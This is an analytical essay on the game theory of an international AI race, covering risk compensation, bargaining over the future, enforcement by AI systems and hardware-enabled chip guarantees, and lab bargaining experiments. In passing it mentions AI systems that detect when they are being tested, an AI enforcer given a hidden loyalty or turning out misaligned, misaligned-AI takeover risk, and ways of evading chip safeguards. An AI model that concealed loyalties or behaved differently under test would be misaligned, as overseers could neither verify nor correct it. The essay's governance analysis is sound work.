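People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model this effect among states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may tempt them to start. The added deployment then offsets some of the safety benefit, or even leaves everyone in more danger.

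A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the condition matters. A state can deploy a cautious AI system, which has a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or a powerful one. If it avoids disaster, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning with the cautious system and an 80 per cent chance with the powerful one. Its rival adds no risk of disaster. The payoffs come from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's victory is worth 1 minus the state's enmity. The state switches to the powerful system once that system's risk of disaster falls below about 11 per cent if enmity is 0.3, or about 22 per cent if enmity is 0.6.

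| Risk of the powerful system | Risk the state runs, enmity 0.3 | Risk the state runs, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose research cuts the powerful system's risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The less hostile state switches to it, and that state's risk rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The more hostile state was already using it, so its risk halves. Once a state has switched, every further improvement makes the world safer, and a hostile state switches while the technology is still quite unsafe. Hostility is still no advantage, because the more hostile state never runs less risk than the other. However hostile it is, a state that has switched runs more risk than it did before switching until the powerful system's risk falls to 2 per cent.

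Risk compensation can give the parties a new reason to settle. While the powerful system's risk is 25 per cent, each state would choose a cautious system anyway, so an agreement to use only cautious systems adds nothing. If the risk falls to 10 per cent and both states switch to the powerful system, neither gains an advantage over the other and both face more danger than before. Both would then benefit from an agreement to return to cautious systems.

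The sudden jumps in the table come from allowing only two systems. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes a related model in which developers can trade safety for performance by degrees. Developers already near their maximum performance have little room to take more risk, so safety research makes them safer. Developers who have been limiting performance for the sake of safety may trade all of a small safety improvement for more performance. A large enough improvement brings them to their maximum performance, after which further progress reduces the danger. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that an improvement would raise the total risk.

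Even alignment that sacrifices little performance might therefore fail to close the gap. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which presents the same model, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that aligns many AI systems with little loss of performance and that every company and government knows about. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before, which leaves Sr unchanged. An agreement that stopped developers from using the breakthrough to gain extra performance would raise Sc, so the breakthrough would have made a settlement more valuable.

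The limited experimental evidence does not point to strong risk compensation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* varied how large the risk could become and found that participants' unsafe choices followed the state of the race, not the level of risk. If governments behaved like the participants, making the technology safer or more dangerous would do little to change how cautiously they acted.

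### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Alignment research can weaken the motive to settle before it has removed the danger. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure to them or fall in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well allow it if the only unsolved problems are illegible. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to deal with the illegible ones. Dai concludes that such work may do more harm than good, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as useful as solving it.

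The same thing could happen to a negotiation. Suppose a race carries a 40 per cent risk of ruin, cooperation would remove all of it, and half of it comes from problems governments can see. With K at 0, governments bargain as if the surplus were 0.2. If researchers then solve the visible problems, the surplus appears to vanish, although a settlement would still save 0.2. A comment below Dai's essay warns that an alignment breakthrough would similarly leave campaigners for restraint who had concentrated on AI takeover without an argument, while other serious problems remained.

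Several replies dispute that visible problems hold back deployment at all. One commenter points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. Another expects competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if they have clear evidence of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai answers that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay deployment. His argument is then still valid, but if few problems would delay deployment, it does not apply to most safety work.

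Other commenters defend work on visible problems because researchers can make progress on them. One argues that safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate failures in experiments and test remedies. The same commenter thinks Anthropic is extremely unlikely to slow down because of flaws in its written account of how its models should behave, so improving that account would make the models safer without bringing dangerous AI closer. Dai also considers a reply, based on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's views, that solving today's visible problems may build the knowledge and skills needed to solve the hidden ones.

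The objection about deployment is also a problem for supporters of a settlement. If leaders ignore dangers they can see, solving those dangers won't hasten deployment, but the dangers won't do much to get governments to negotiate either. Dai's argument and the argument that shared danger helps agreement both depend on leaders responding to visible risks.

In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. A government that accepted this would not treat solving the known problems as proof that a race was safe. But it would have to make concessions over a danger nobody could describe, which would be hard when its rival may suspect a bluff.

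### What would be left to settle after alignment

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and alignment would remove only one of them, takeover by misaligned AI. The other four could occur even if every AI obeyed its users. Stafford and colleagues give accidental escalation in a crisis and uncontrolled proliferation as examples of shared risks, and well-aligned systems could contribute to both.

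Alignment might even make a preventive war more likely. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence if it expects the rival to lose control of it, but also if it expects the rival to control it perfectly. Suppose a race carries a 30 per cent risk of takeover and, if there is no takeover, a 10 per cent risk of a war that ruins both sides. The total risk is 37 per cent. If alignment eliminates the risk of takeover but doubles the risk of war, the total falls to 20 per cent. With K at 0, the surplus from a settlement that prevents all of this risk falls from 0.37 to 0.2, and the share of the future that goes to a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning rises from 69 to 74 per cent.

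Domination differs from a shared catastrophe because one side's loss would be the other's gain. Fear of it creates a surplus from settling only if the parties are risk-averse, and in Forethought's example most of that surplus disappears when one side is almost sure to win. Progress on alignment would therefore weaken the case for a settlement most when one power was far ahead, which is also when the weaker power would most need one.

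However, a settlement depends on some degree of alignment. A guaranteed 30 per cent of the solar system is worth nothing if the AI systems that run it ignore the guarantee. AI systems that both parties trusted might also help to enforce a deal.

Alignment would also make it more urgent to decide whose instructions the AI follows. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one commenter suggests that many philosophical questions could wait until after AGI if the AGI accepted correction, but acknowledges the difficulty that someone has to decide when and how to correct it. Two rival governments would each want to make those decisions.

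### How far the danger has receded

The people building the most advanced systems do not behave as if alignment had caught up with capabilities. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This is a reason to discount the executives' statements, but it applies less to the computer scientists.

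Outsiders have trouble checking for themselves because AI systems can often detect tests and because companies have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they have released. These unreleased systems make restraint harder to verify and to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before a system becomes public lets a firm build a bigger secret lead, and at intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

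Published estimates of the danger vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes its higher figure of 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and notes that Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a transition with almost no safety effort. Its lower figure of 25 per cent is the chance that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. These are estimates of different things, so comparing them cannot show whether the danger has been rising or falling.

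The most useful part of the AI Futures Project's example for a settlement is its figure for more careful development. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 per cent. If we use these figures for racing and cooperating, Sr is 0.25 and Sc is 0.60, a gap of 0.35. Nash's solution would give a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning about 63 per cent of the future. In the lower-risk case, where the chance of catastrophe falls from 25 to 10 per cent, the gap is 0.15 and the same party gets 75 per cent.

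Both pairs of estimates are judgements about regulated companies, and two governments might cooperate better or worse than those companies would. But the gap in each pair is far wider than 0.02, which would leave almost nothing to bargain over. If cooperation became no safer, new alignment methods would have to cut the risk from a full-speed race from 75 to 42 per cent to shrink the larger gap to 0.02. The racing developers would also have to use those methods without taking more risks in response.

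## When to settle, and what could hold the settlement

A gap that wide would leave the parties a lot to gain from a deal. They would still have to decide when to make it, and each would need some assurance that the other would keep it. Forethought argues for settling early, while neither side knows who would win.

### Why delay is costly

The surplus in Forethought's example of 10,000 units is largest at even odds and falls faster and faster as the odds move towards certainty. A move towards certainty therefore lowers the surplus by more than an equal move back towards even odds would raise it.

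The powers cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If both thought that A's chance of winning would soon rise from 80 to 85 per cent, they would already put it at 85. News can raise or lower the odds, but the average change is zero. On average, news also reduces the surplus.

For example, suppose A's chance is 80 per cent today, and both powers expect to learn next year that it is really 65 or 95 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be either 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633.

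The leader, A, may still want to wait. If the powers always split the surplus equally in units, A gets 5,789 units by settling today, or either 5,186 or 8,154 by settling next year. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, A values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units, so it waits. B gets 4,211 units by settling today, but values waiting only as much as a guaranteed 2,981.

Forethought's answer is a side payment. B can offer A at least 714 units more than the equal split, and both powers will prefer settling today to waiting if A gets between 6,503 and 7,019 units. Forethought says this payment comes out of the surplus that delay would destroy, but the range of deals that both prefer spans only 516 units, while the expected surplus falls by 1,776. In this model, delay makes the powers' shares uncertain but destroys no resources, since they would still divide 10,000 units next year.

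### Rules that remove the reason to wait

Whether the leader gains by waiting depends on how the parties divide the surplus. Thomson and Chun studied the general problem in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1990). Their central axiom requires every party to be at least as willing to settle now, based on its expected no-deal payoff, as to wait until the uncertainty is resolved (Bossert and Peters, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, 1999).

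A rule that gives both parties equal gains in utility meets this requirement. If they wait, each can expect today's no-deal payoff plus the same average gain. Since neither likes gambling, some guaranteed deal today is at least as good for both as waiting, and the rule picks a deal that gives each at least that average gain.

The table applies three rules to the example. Each figure for waiting is the guaranteed amount that a power would value as much as next year's gamble.

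| Rule | A today | A if it waits | B today | B if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus in units | 5,789 | 6,503 | 4,211 | 2,981 |
| Nash's solution | 7,848 | 7,753 | 2,152 | 1,494 |
| Equal gains in utility | 9,960 | 9,697 | 40 | 39 |

Equal gains would leave B with almost nothing, because on a logarithmic scale B's rise from 6 units to 40 counts for as much as A's rise from 1,585 to 9,960. Nash's solution gives B much more, and in this example A still prefers to settle today. But if A had a 95 per cent chance and expected to learn that its true chance was either 90 or 100 per cent, it would do slightly better by waiting.

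Forethought's model has no risk of ruin, and its timing argument depends on the powers' dislike of gambling. If they value every unit equally, the surplus is q(1 + 2K) whoever is ahead, so news about the odds does not reduce it. The risk of ruin gives such powers a different reason to settle early, because they may keep racing while they talk. If that risk is 5 per cent a year, two years of talks would carry a risk of almost 10 per cent.

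The argument also depends on both powers seeing the same odds. A power with a secret lead may expect the odds to shift in its favor once the lead becomes known, so an offer based on the public odds will not satisfy it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds that this is hard to fix, because no rule can both avoid waste and make the outcome depend on the parties' private no-deal payoffs if the parties can trade utility at a constant rate or if those payoffs are independent. The leader might then have to reveal its lead or wait until it becomes apparent.

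### Holding out over a permanent deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, identifies another source of delay. Two states want to cooperate but prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. The more they care about the future, the easier it is to enforce a deal, but the longer they hold out for a better one.

Suppose two states can split a benefit of 1 a year only 60–40 or 40–60, and each loses 0.5 a year until they agree. If they do not settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of about 2 years when they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and about 11 years at 1 per cent. If each loses 2 a year instead, the delay at 1 per cent falls to about 4 years. A known shared loss therefore speeds agreement. Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when a deal covers a shorter period than when it is meant to last for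 ever, which is a point in favour of temporary agreements.

### The case for waiting

An early deal could be a serious mistake. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. The parties may find that they didn't need the protection a deal gave them, like someone who insures a house that never burns down. More worryingly, they may later realize that they reasoned poorly when they signed. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold them for trivial sums. Governments dividing the solar system might understand its value no better than those citizens understood the value of their vouchers. They might also rely on AI advisers that they did not fully trust, and their countries' values could change after the deal had become permanent.

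Uncertainty about the total can also make early commitments risky. In *Preemption or Wait and See?*, a model of when to commit in bargaining, each party can fix its demand before anyone knows how much there is to share, and talks fail if the total turns out to be too small to meet the demands. Dividing the total by percentage instead of in fixed amounts would avoid this danger. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, consider cases where waiting would bring a larger surplus. In theory, parties never settle too early if everyone has to consent, but they can if a majority decides. The laboratory results support this. Settling too early is therefore more likely in a coalition of several powers than between two that can each refuse.

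By the time the parties understand the stakes, they may also know who is winning, and the winner will have little reason to share. One compromise is to agree on shares early and decide later how to use them. The parties could also divide only part of the resources at first. Forethought suggests a similar cap for individuals, who might be allowed to commit, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claims.

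Forethought also suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal if it judges that the parties agreed to it unwisely. That could protect individuals, but it would be dangerous in a deal between great powers, because whichever power had pulled ahead would want the model to cancel it.

### Balanced growth and retaliation

No court can make a great power keep its word, so Forethought considers several substitutes. One is for the powers to grow in step, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast or takes more than its share. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, both care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive.

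The power that first discovers a decisive technology is the most likely to break out, and it would probably do so soon after the discovery. Its rival could count data centres by satellite but might not notice a new algorithm or weapon design. Forethought worries that the key technologies could be easy to accumulate in secret.

Fearon's model shows how quickly a state would have to respond to its rival's cheating to deter it. Suppose two states divide benefits of 1 a year from cooperation, each loses 0.5 a year if cooperation collapses, and a state that cheats undetected gets 20 a year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, an even split lasts if each can detect and answer cheating within a year. A state with only a fifth of the benefits would cheat unless its rival could respond within about eight months. These limits do not apply if cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage before the rival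 responds, because detection would then come too late for retaliation.

The powers could try to postpone that moment by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons to preserve this kind of vulnerability. Similarly, each power could keep the means to disable the other's AI, so that a small lead would not be enough to break out safely.

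### Agreements in stages

A deal could instead cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, after which the parties would negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

Under such a deal, the stronger party can break out legally by refusing to renew on the old terms. Its rival knows long in advance when the deal will expire, but this may not help, because both may race to be in the better position by then.

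How each stage divides the gains can also affect the final shares. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) uses the fact that Nash's solution stays the same if the no-deal payoffs move part of the way towards it. In the earlier example, no-deal payoffs of 30 and 10 led to shares of 60 and 40. A first stage could take the parties halfway, to 45 and 25. If they could keep these amounts when later talks failed, the final shares would still be 60 and 40. If the first stage instead gave them 50 and 20 to keep, the final shares would be 65 and 35.

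*The IAEA Solution* explains another weakness of paying the laggard money in stages. Once the leader is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race effectively, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A pact to share technology avoids both problems, because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

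The leader could still cheat by withholding its most important discoveries. The laggard would probably notice if the leader turned them into products, but not if the leader used them only inside its laboratories. The paper shows that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. By its count, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, although alliances also discouraged many of the others.

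### AI systems as enforcers

AI might let a power bind itself to a deal. Besides systems that retaliate against a rival, Forethought imagines each power installing AI systems that would damage its own country if its government broke the deal. With either kind, a government could keep a secret override and use it to break the deal years later, once it was ahead. Inspectors would have to find the override before it was used, because its first use might decide the outcome.

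The two powers could instead build a shared enforcer, an impartial military force run by AI and strong enough to deter either of them. Historically, such a force would have been the first thing each side tried to capture. Forethought suggests that capture is less of a problem with AI, because the powers could design the enforcer together so that its motives were tamper-proof and easy to verify. That is optimistic, since nobody can yet verify an AI system's goals so reliably. One power could give the enforcer a hidden loyalty while building it, or the enforcer could turn out to be misaligned. If the powers discovered either problem only after the enforcer was operating, neither power would be strong enough to stop it.

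The powers could also merge some of their functions, as European Union members merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. The country hosting the computers could seize them, and would be most tempted to do so when the system was nearly finished. The other country would know at once, but could do little if it had closed its own laboratories. Placing computers in both countries would help. A partner could also copy the system and continue work in secret, which would be much harder to notice than a seizure.

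### Guarantees built into chips

Chips may be easier to inspect than an AI system's goals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor and tamper protection. The processor could prove how the chip had been used or enforce agreed rules on its use.

Their model asks whether a state would gain by secretly breaking an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 and winning a race is worth U, while losing and ruin are both worth 0. Once the other side detects the breach, an unrestricted race follows. It ends in ruin with probability q, and if it does not, the defector wins with probability p. The agreement is stable if

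U(1 − q)p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that U is at most 1.5 and q is at least 0.1. A state that valued resources linearly would put U between 2 and 10, and one that cared only about keeping its present position would put it near 1, so 1.5 is a compromise. They set the minimum for q at double the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous. With these values, a defector would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning.

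The table below extends their calculation to other values. It shows the chance of winning that would make defection worthwhile.

| Value of winning, compared with keeping the deal | 5% danger | 10% danger | 30% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (an even split with Forethought's utility) | 97% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 1.5 (Aarne and Petrie's assumption) | 70% | 74% | 95% |
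| 2 (an even split, every unit valued equally) | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3.3 (a 30% share, every unit valued equally) | 32% | 33% | 43% |

The result depends much more on how states value victory than on moderate differences in danger. If they value every unit equally, even a small advantage from cheating first can break an even split. (Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable at any odds once q exceeds 1/U, but their own condition puts this threshold at 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5.)

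The two uses of the chips fail in different ways. If the chips only prove how their owners use them, a rival can detect a breach quickly and respond, which keeps the defector's chance near one half. But both sides can then immediately put powerful chips to forbidden uses, so the race could be very fast. If the chips enforce rules, breaking out is harder, but a state that finds a way around the rules gains a larger advantage because its rival's chips are still restricted. A software flaw could remove the restrictions from huge numbers of chips at once.

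Inspectors would have a good chance of catching large-scale tampering. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a powerful model, and the same inspections would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that chip.

A state could also exploit updates to the rules. If chips lock when their rules expire, a state that has secretly freed its own chips could refuse to approve the next update and so disable every other state's. Letting any one state extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could then use an extension to avoid stricter rules that it had publicly accepted.

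Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is crude. It treats defection as all or nothing, although real disputes might begin with a refused inspection. It also leaves out the possibility that a defector far enough ahead could slow down and make its AI safer. Most importantly, it assigns defeat by a rival the same value as ruin, but most states would probably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a defector would need a 68 per cent chance of winning instead of 74 per cent.

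A state that is ahead might not join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could suit even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, but with U at 1.5, the danger would have to exceed about 17 per cent for an equal agreement to be worth more to that state than racing. At 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and an equal agreement is worth 1. The laggard would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, much like Forethought's side payment.

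## Do people settle more readily when breakdown is worse?

The size of the concession the laggard must make depends on what each side could expect without a deal. In Nash's solution with linear utilities, a party that would get one more unit if talks failed gets half a unit more in the settlement, and its rival gets half a unit less. Economists have tested this and other predictions of bargaining theory by having students bargain over small sums of money.

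### How closely shares follow the no-deal payoffs

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave pairs of people a sum to divide and drew each person's no-deal payoff at random, between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum. Both people knew both payoffs. Their shares responded to these payoffs in the predicted direction, but only about half as strongly as predicted. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can explain this weak response, but dislike of risk cannot.

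In a second experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people, mostly students, bargained in pairs over £10 at the University of Aberdeen. They earned their no-deal payoffs by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string. Some pairs made one simultaneous demand each and received their no-deal payoffs if the demands totalled more than £10. The others had two minutes to exchange offers. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and so would have lost money by accepting an even split.

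The table shows how strongly demands responded to the two no-deal payoffs, as a percentage of the response that the theory predicts.

| | One simultaneous demand each | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither no-deal payoff above half | 27% | 67% |
| One no-deal payoff above half | 70% | 82% |

Only the 82 per cent figure is statistically compatible with a full response. Earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review found responses ranging from a little under half to nearly nine tenths of the predicted size. In the earlier example, Nash's solution divided 100 units into shares of 60 and 40 when the no-deal payoffs were 30 and 10. If the parties responded like the students, they would get about 57 and 43 after exchanging offers, or about 53 and 47 if they made simultaneous demands that were compatible.

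Much of the difference arises because people are drawn to an even split. Among pairs that reached a deal by exchanging offers, 42 per cent split the money equally when neither no-deal payoff was above half the money, compared with 8 per cent when one was. This suggests that shared danger could change the terms of a deal more abruptly than Nash's solution implies. In the earlier model, where ruin is no worse than losing, a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning prefers an even split to a race once the risk of ruin exceeds 37.5 per cent. At that point Nash's solution still gives it 69 per cent of the future, but many of the students in its position would have settled for half.

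The procedure also affected whether the students agreed at all. Pairs who exchanged offers reached a deal 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for pairs who made simultaneous demands. The second group faced DiGiovanni's problem of incompatible demands.

### When a fight costs more

Both of these experiments are about how the money is divided. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, tested more directly whether a worse breakdown makes agreement more likely. They had 316 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 200 units, worth €14. If talks failed, one student, the favourite, kept all 200 units and the other, the underdog, got 10. The underdog could instead escalate, which cost both students the same amount and gave the underdog a chance of taking 80 units from the favourite.

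| | Cheap fight, good odds | Costly fight, good odds | Cheap fight, poor odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog's chance of winning | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Cost of the fight to each student | 10 | 58 | 10 |
| Underdog's average payoff from a fight | 56 | 8 | 8 |
| Favourite's average payoff from a fight | 134 | 86 | 182 |
| Talks that failed | 53% | 37% | 49% |
| Underdogs who chose to escalate | 86% | 60% | 56% |

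Raising the cost of a fight from 10 to 58 units reduced failed talks from 53 to 37 per cent. This supports the view that danger helps agreement, though the effect is modest for an almost sixfold increase in cost. Standard theory predicts that talks would always fail at the higher cost. An underdog who cared only about money would accept the impasse, worth 10 units, rather than start a fight worth 8 on average, and a favourite who knew this would offer nothing. But 60 per cent of underdogs chose to fight, which cost them 2 units on average, or 14 euro cents, and cost the favourite 114 units. Favourites bargained less aggressively when a fight was costly, presumably because they took the threat seriously.

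Fights were less common when they were more destructive, but the average loss was greater. If underdogs whose talks had failed escalated at the average rate, a fight broke out in about 46 per cent of pairs when it destroyed 20 units and 22 per cent when it destroyed 116. The average loss per pair therefore rose from about 9 units to 26.

Miettinen and colleagues also compared fights with an uncertain result and fights that gave each student the average payoff for certain. With the costly fight, 73 per cent of underdogs escalated when the result was uncertain and 48 per cent when it was certain. People who dislike risk should have escalated less when the result was uncertain. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that the underdogs felt their inferior position as a loss, and people often gamble to escape a loss. The powers in Forethought's example dislike gambling, but a government that already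 considered itself the loser might behave more like the underdogs in Jena and take the gamble of a race.

Economists have asked the same question about strikes. According to the joint-cost theory, strikes are rarer when they cost the two sides more in total. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, had people bargain in successive periods over a sum that shrank while they disagreed. Disagreement was frequent and did not decline with experience, and the results gave the theory only some support. Among studies of real strikes, Pantsios and Polachek (2017) list four that strongly support the theory and three that do not. They show that higher costs need not reduce strikes if the costs rise more for one side than for the other. An AI settlement could be affected similarly if one side fears catastrophe more than the other.

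A large surplus does seem to help overconfident people reach agreement. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which pairs bargained after doing an easy or a hard task. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task, which tends to make people overconfident. These failures occurred when there was little to gain from agreeing. When there was a lot to gain, every pair that had done the easy task reached a deal, and most split the money equally. This fits the earlier calculation in which enough danger offsets two governments' exaggerated hopes of winning, though the experiment involved no danger.

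### Paying a rival not to fight

Side payments are one way to bring a reluctant party into a deal. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested them with 104 students at an American university. Pairs competed for a prize of 60 points, worth $2. Students spent points to compete and could not get them back, and a student who spent two thirds of the pair's total had a two-thirds chance of winning. In theory, each should spend 15 points and expect to come out 15 ahead. The students spent about 29 each, so pairs kept an average of 1.4 of the 60 points.

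In two other versions, one student could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest. Accepting the money ended the dispute in the binding version, but in the non-binding version the recipient could take it and fight anyway.

| | No payments | Non-binding payments | Binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that avoided a contest | None | 14% | 68% |
| Average offer | – | 11 | 26 |
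| Points a pair kept, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

The gap between 14 and 68 per cent strongly supports the idea that commitment matters. But non-binding payments did better than the theory predicts. In theory nobody would offer one, yet students did so in more than two thirds of cases, and a few recipients kept the peace although they had nothing to gain by it. Most of the benefit came from students who still fought but spent less. Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that students who made larger offers then spent less in the contest, so offers may have signalled goodwill. An AI agreement that nobody could enforce might likewise make a race less intense without ending it.

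Binding payments did worse than predicted because recipients rejected about a third of the offers. The average rejected offer was 23 points, while a contest in that version left a student with only about 3.5. Recipients may have enjoyed winning, or resented a rival for being lucky enough to make the offer. They accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20 points, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. A leading power that offered its rival barely more than the rival could expect from a race would be making the kind of offer that students in this experiment rarely accepted.

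*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) combines laboratory tests of Fearon's explanations, including the commitment problem, with a case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War. The case study checks whether the laboratory results are realistic. This check is useful because a government that fears what may happen over the next ten years is in a very different position from a student who cannot trust a partner during a short experiment.

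### Groups that could lose everything together

In the cases discussed so far, the harm from a breakdown comes from a fight. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game about climate change in which the harm is a disaster that strikes everyone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in every one of ten rounds they can each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the version, that they all lose their remaining money.

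An equal contribution is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. Reaching the target therefore leaves players better off only when the risk is above 50 per cent, and at 90 per cent they keep five times as much as they could expect if nobody contributed. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target at 90 per cent. Players contributed more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin. That is the worst possible result, since they contributed most of the money needed and still faced the disaster.

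These failures can happen even when everyone is rational. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* explains that the game has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, as does the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in an AI race. A player who expects the others to contribute too little does best by keeping the money, even when the danger is severe.

Many researchers have reused the design, and several of their variations bear on a settlement between unequal powers:

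- Talking helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players then kept contributing even when the group had fallen behind, but messages did not move committed free riders.
- Inequality distorts the burden. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poorer players contributed disproportionately. In the earlier bargaining model, the party with less to lose holds out for better terms, so the poor would be expected to give less.
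- Smaller agreements may be worth having. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared purely global cooperation with an approach that also works through smaller groups, and found in favour of the latter.

### Not knowing where the disaster begins

In Milinski's game, everyone knows that €120 is enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how much damage the disaster would do, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

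Milinski's stakes can show why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose first that the target is known to be €120 and the group is exactly on course to reach it, but the chance of losing everything after a failure could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent. A player who holds back €1 makes the group fail and will probably lose more than €20, so the exact chance within that range hardly matters.

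Now suppose the risk after a failure is 90 per cent, but the target could be anywhere from €90 to €150. The group would do best to contribute €150, which is certain to be enough and leaves each player with €15. But a player who then holds back €1 raises the chance of disaster by only 1.5 percentage points, which costs that player about 23 cents and the six players together about €1.35. Each player gains by holding back a little, although the group loses, so the trust dilemma has turned into something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

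An AI race looks more like the second case. Governments do not know how capable a system can become before its developers lose control of it, and going slightly faster adds only slightly to the danger. Better evidence of where a catastrophe would begin may therefore encourage restraint more than better evidence that it would be terrible. A treaty can set a definite limit even if nobody knows the true one, but states would then need a separate reason to respect it, such as the prospect of retaliation.

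### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments ranged from $2 to €40, and the worst outcome was losing money that the experimenter had provided. Rejecting an insulting offer can cost a student less than a dollar. A government that rejected such an offer in an AI negotiation might be accepting a chance of extinction, so it could be expected to accept more unfairness to avoid that risk. Anbarci and Feltovich found that moderate changes in the stakes made little difference, but no laboratory can reproduce stakes close to those of an AI race.

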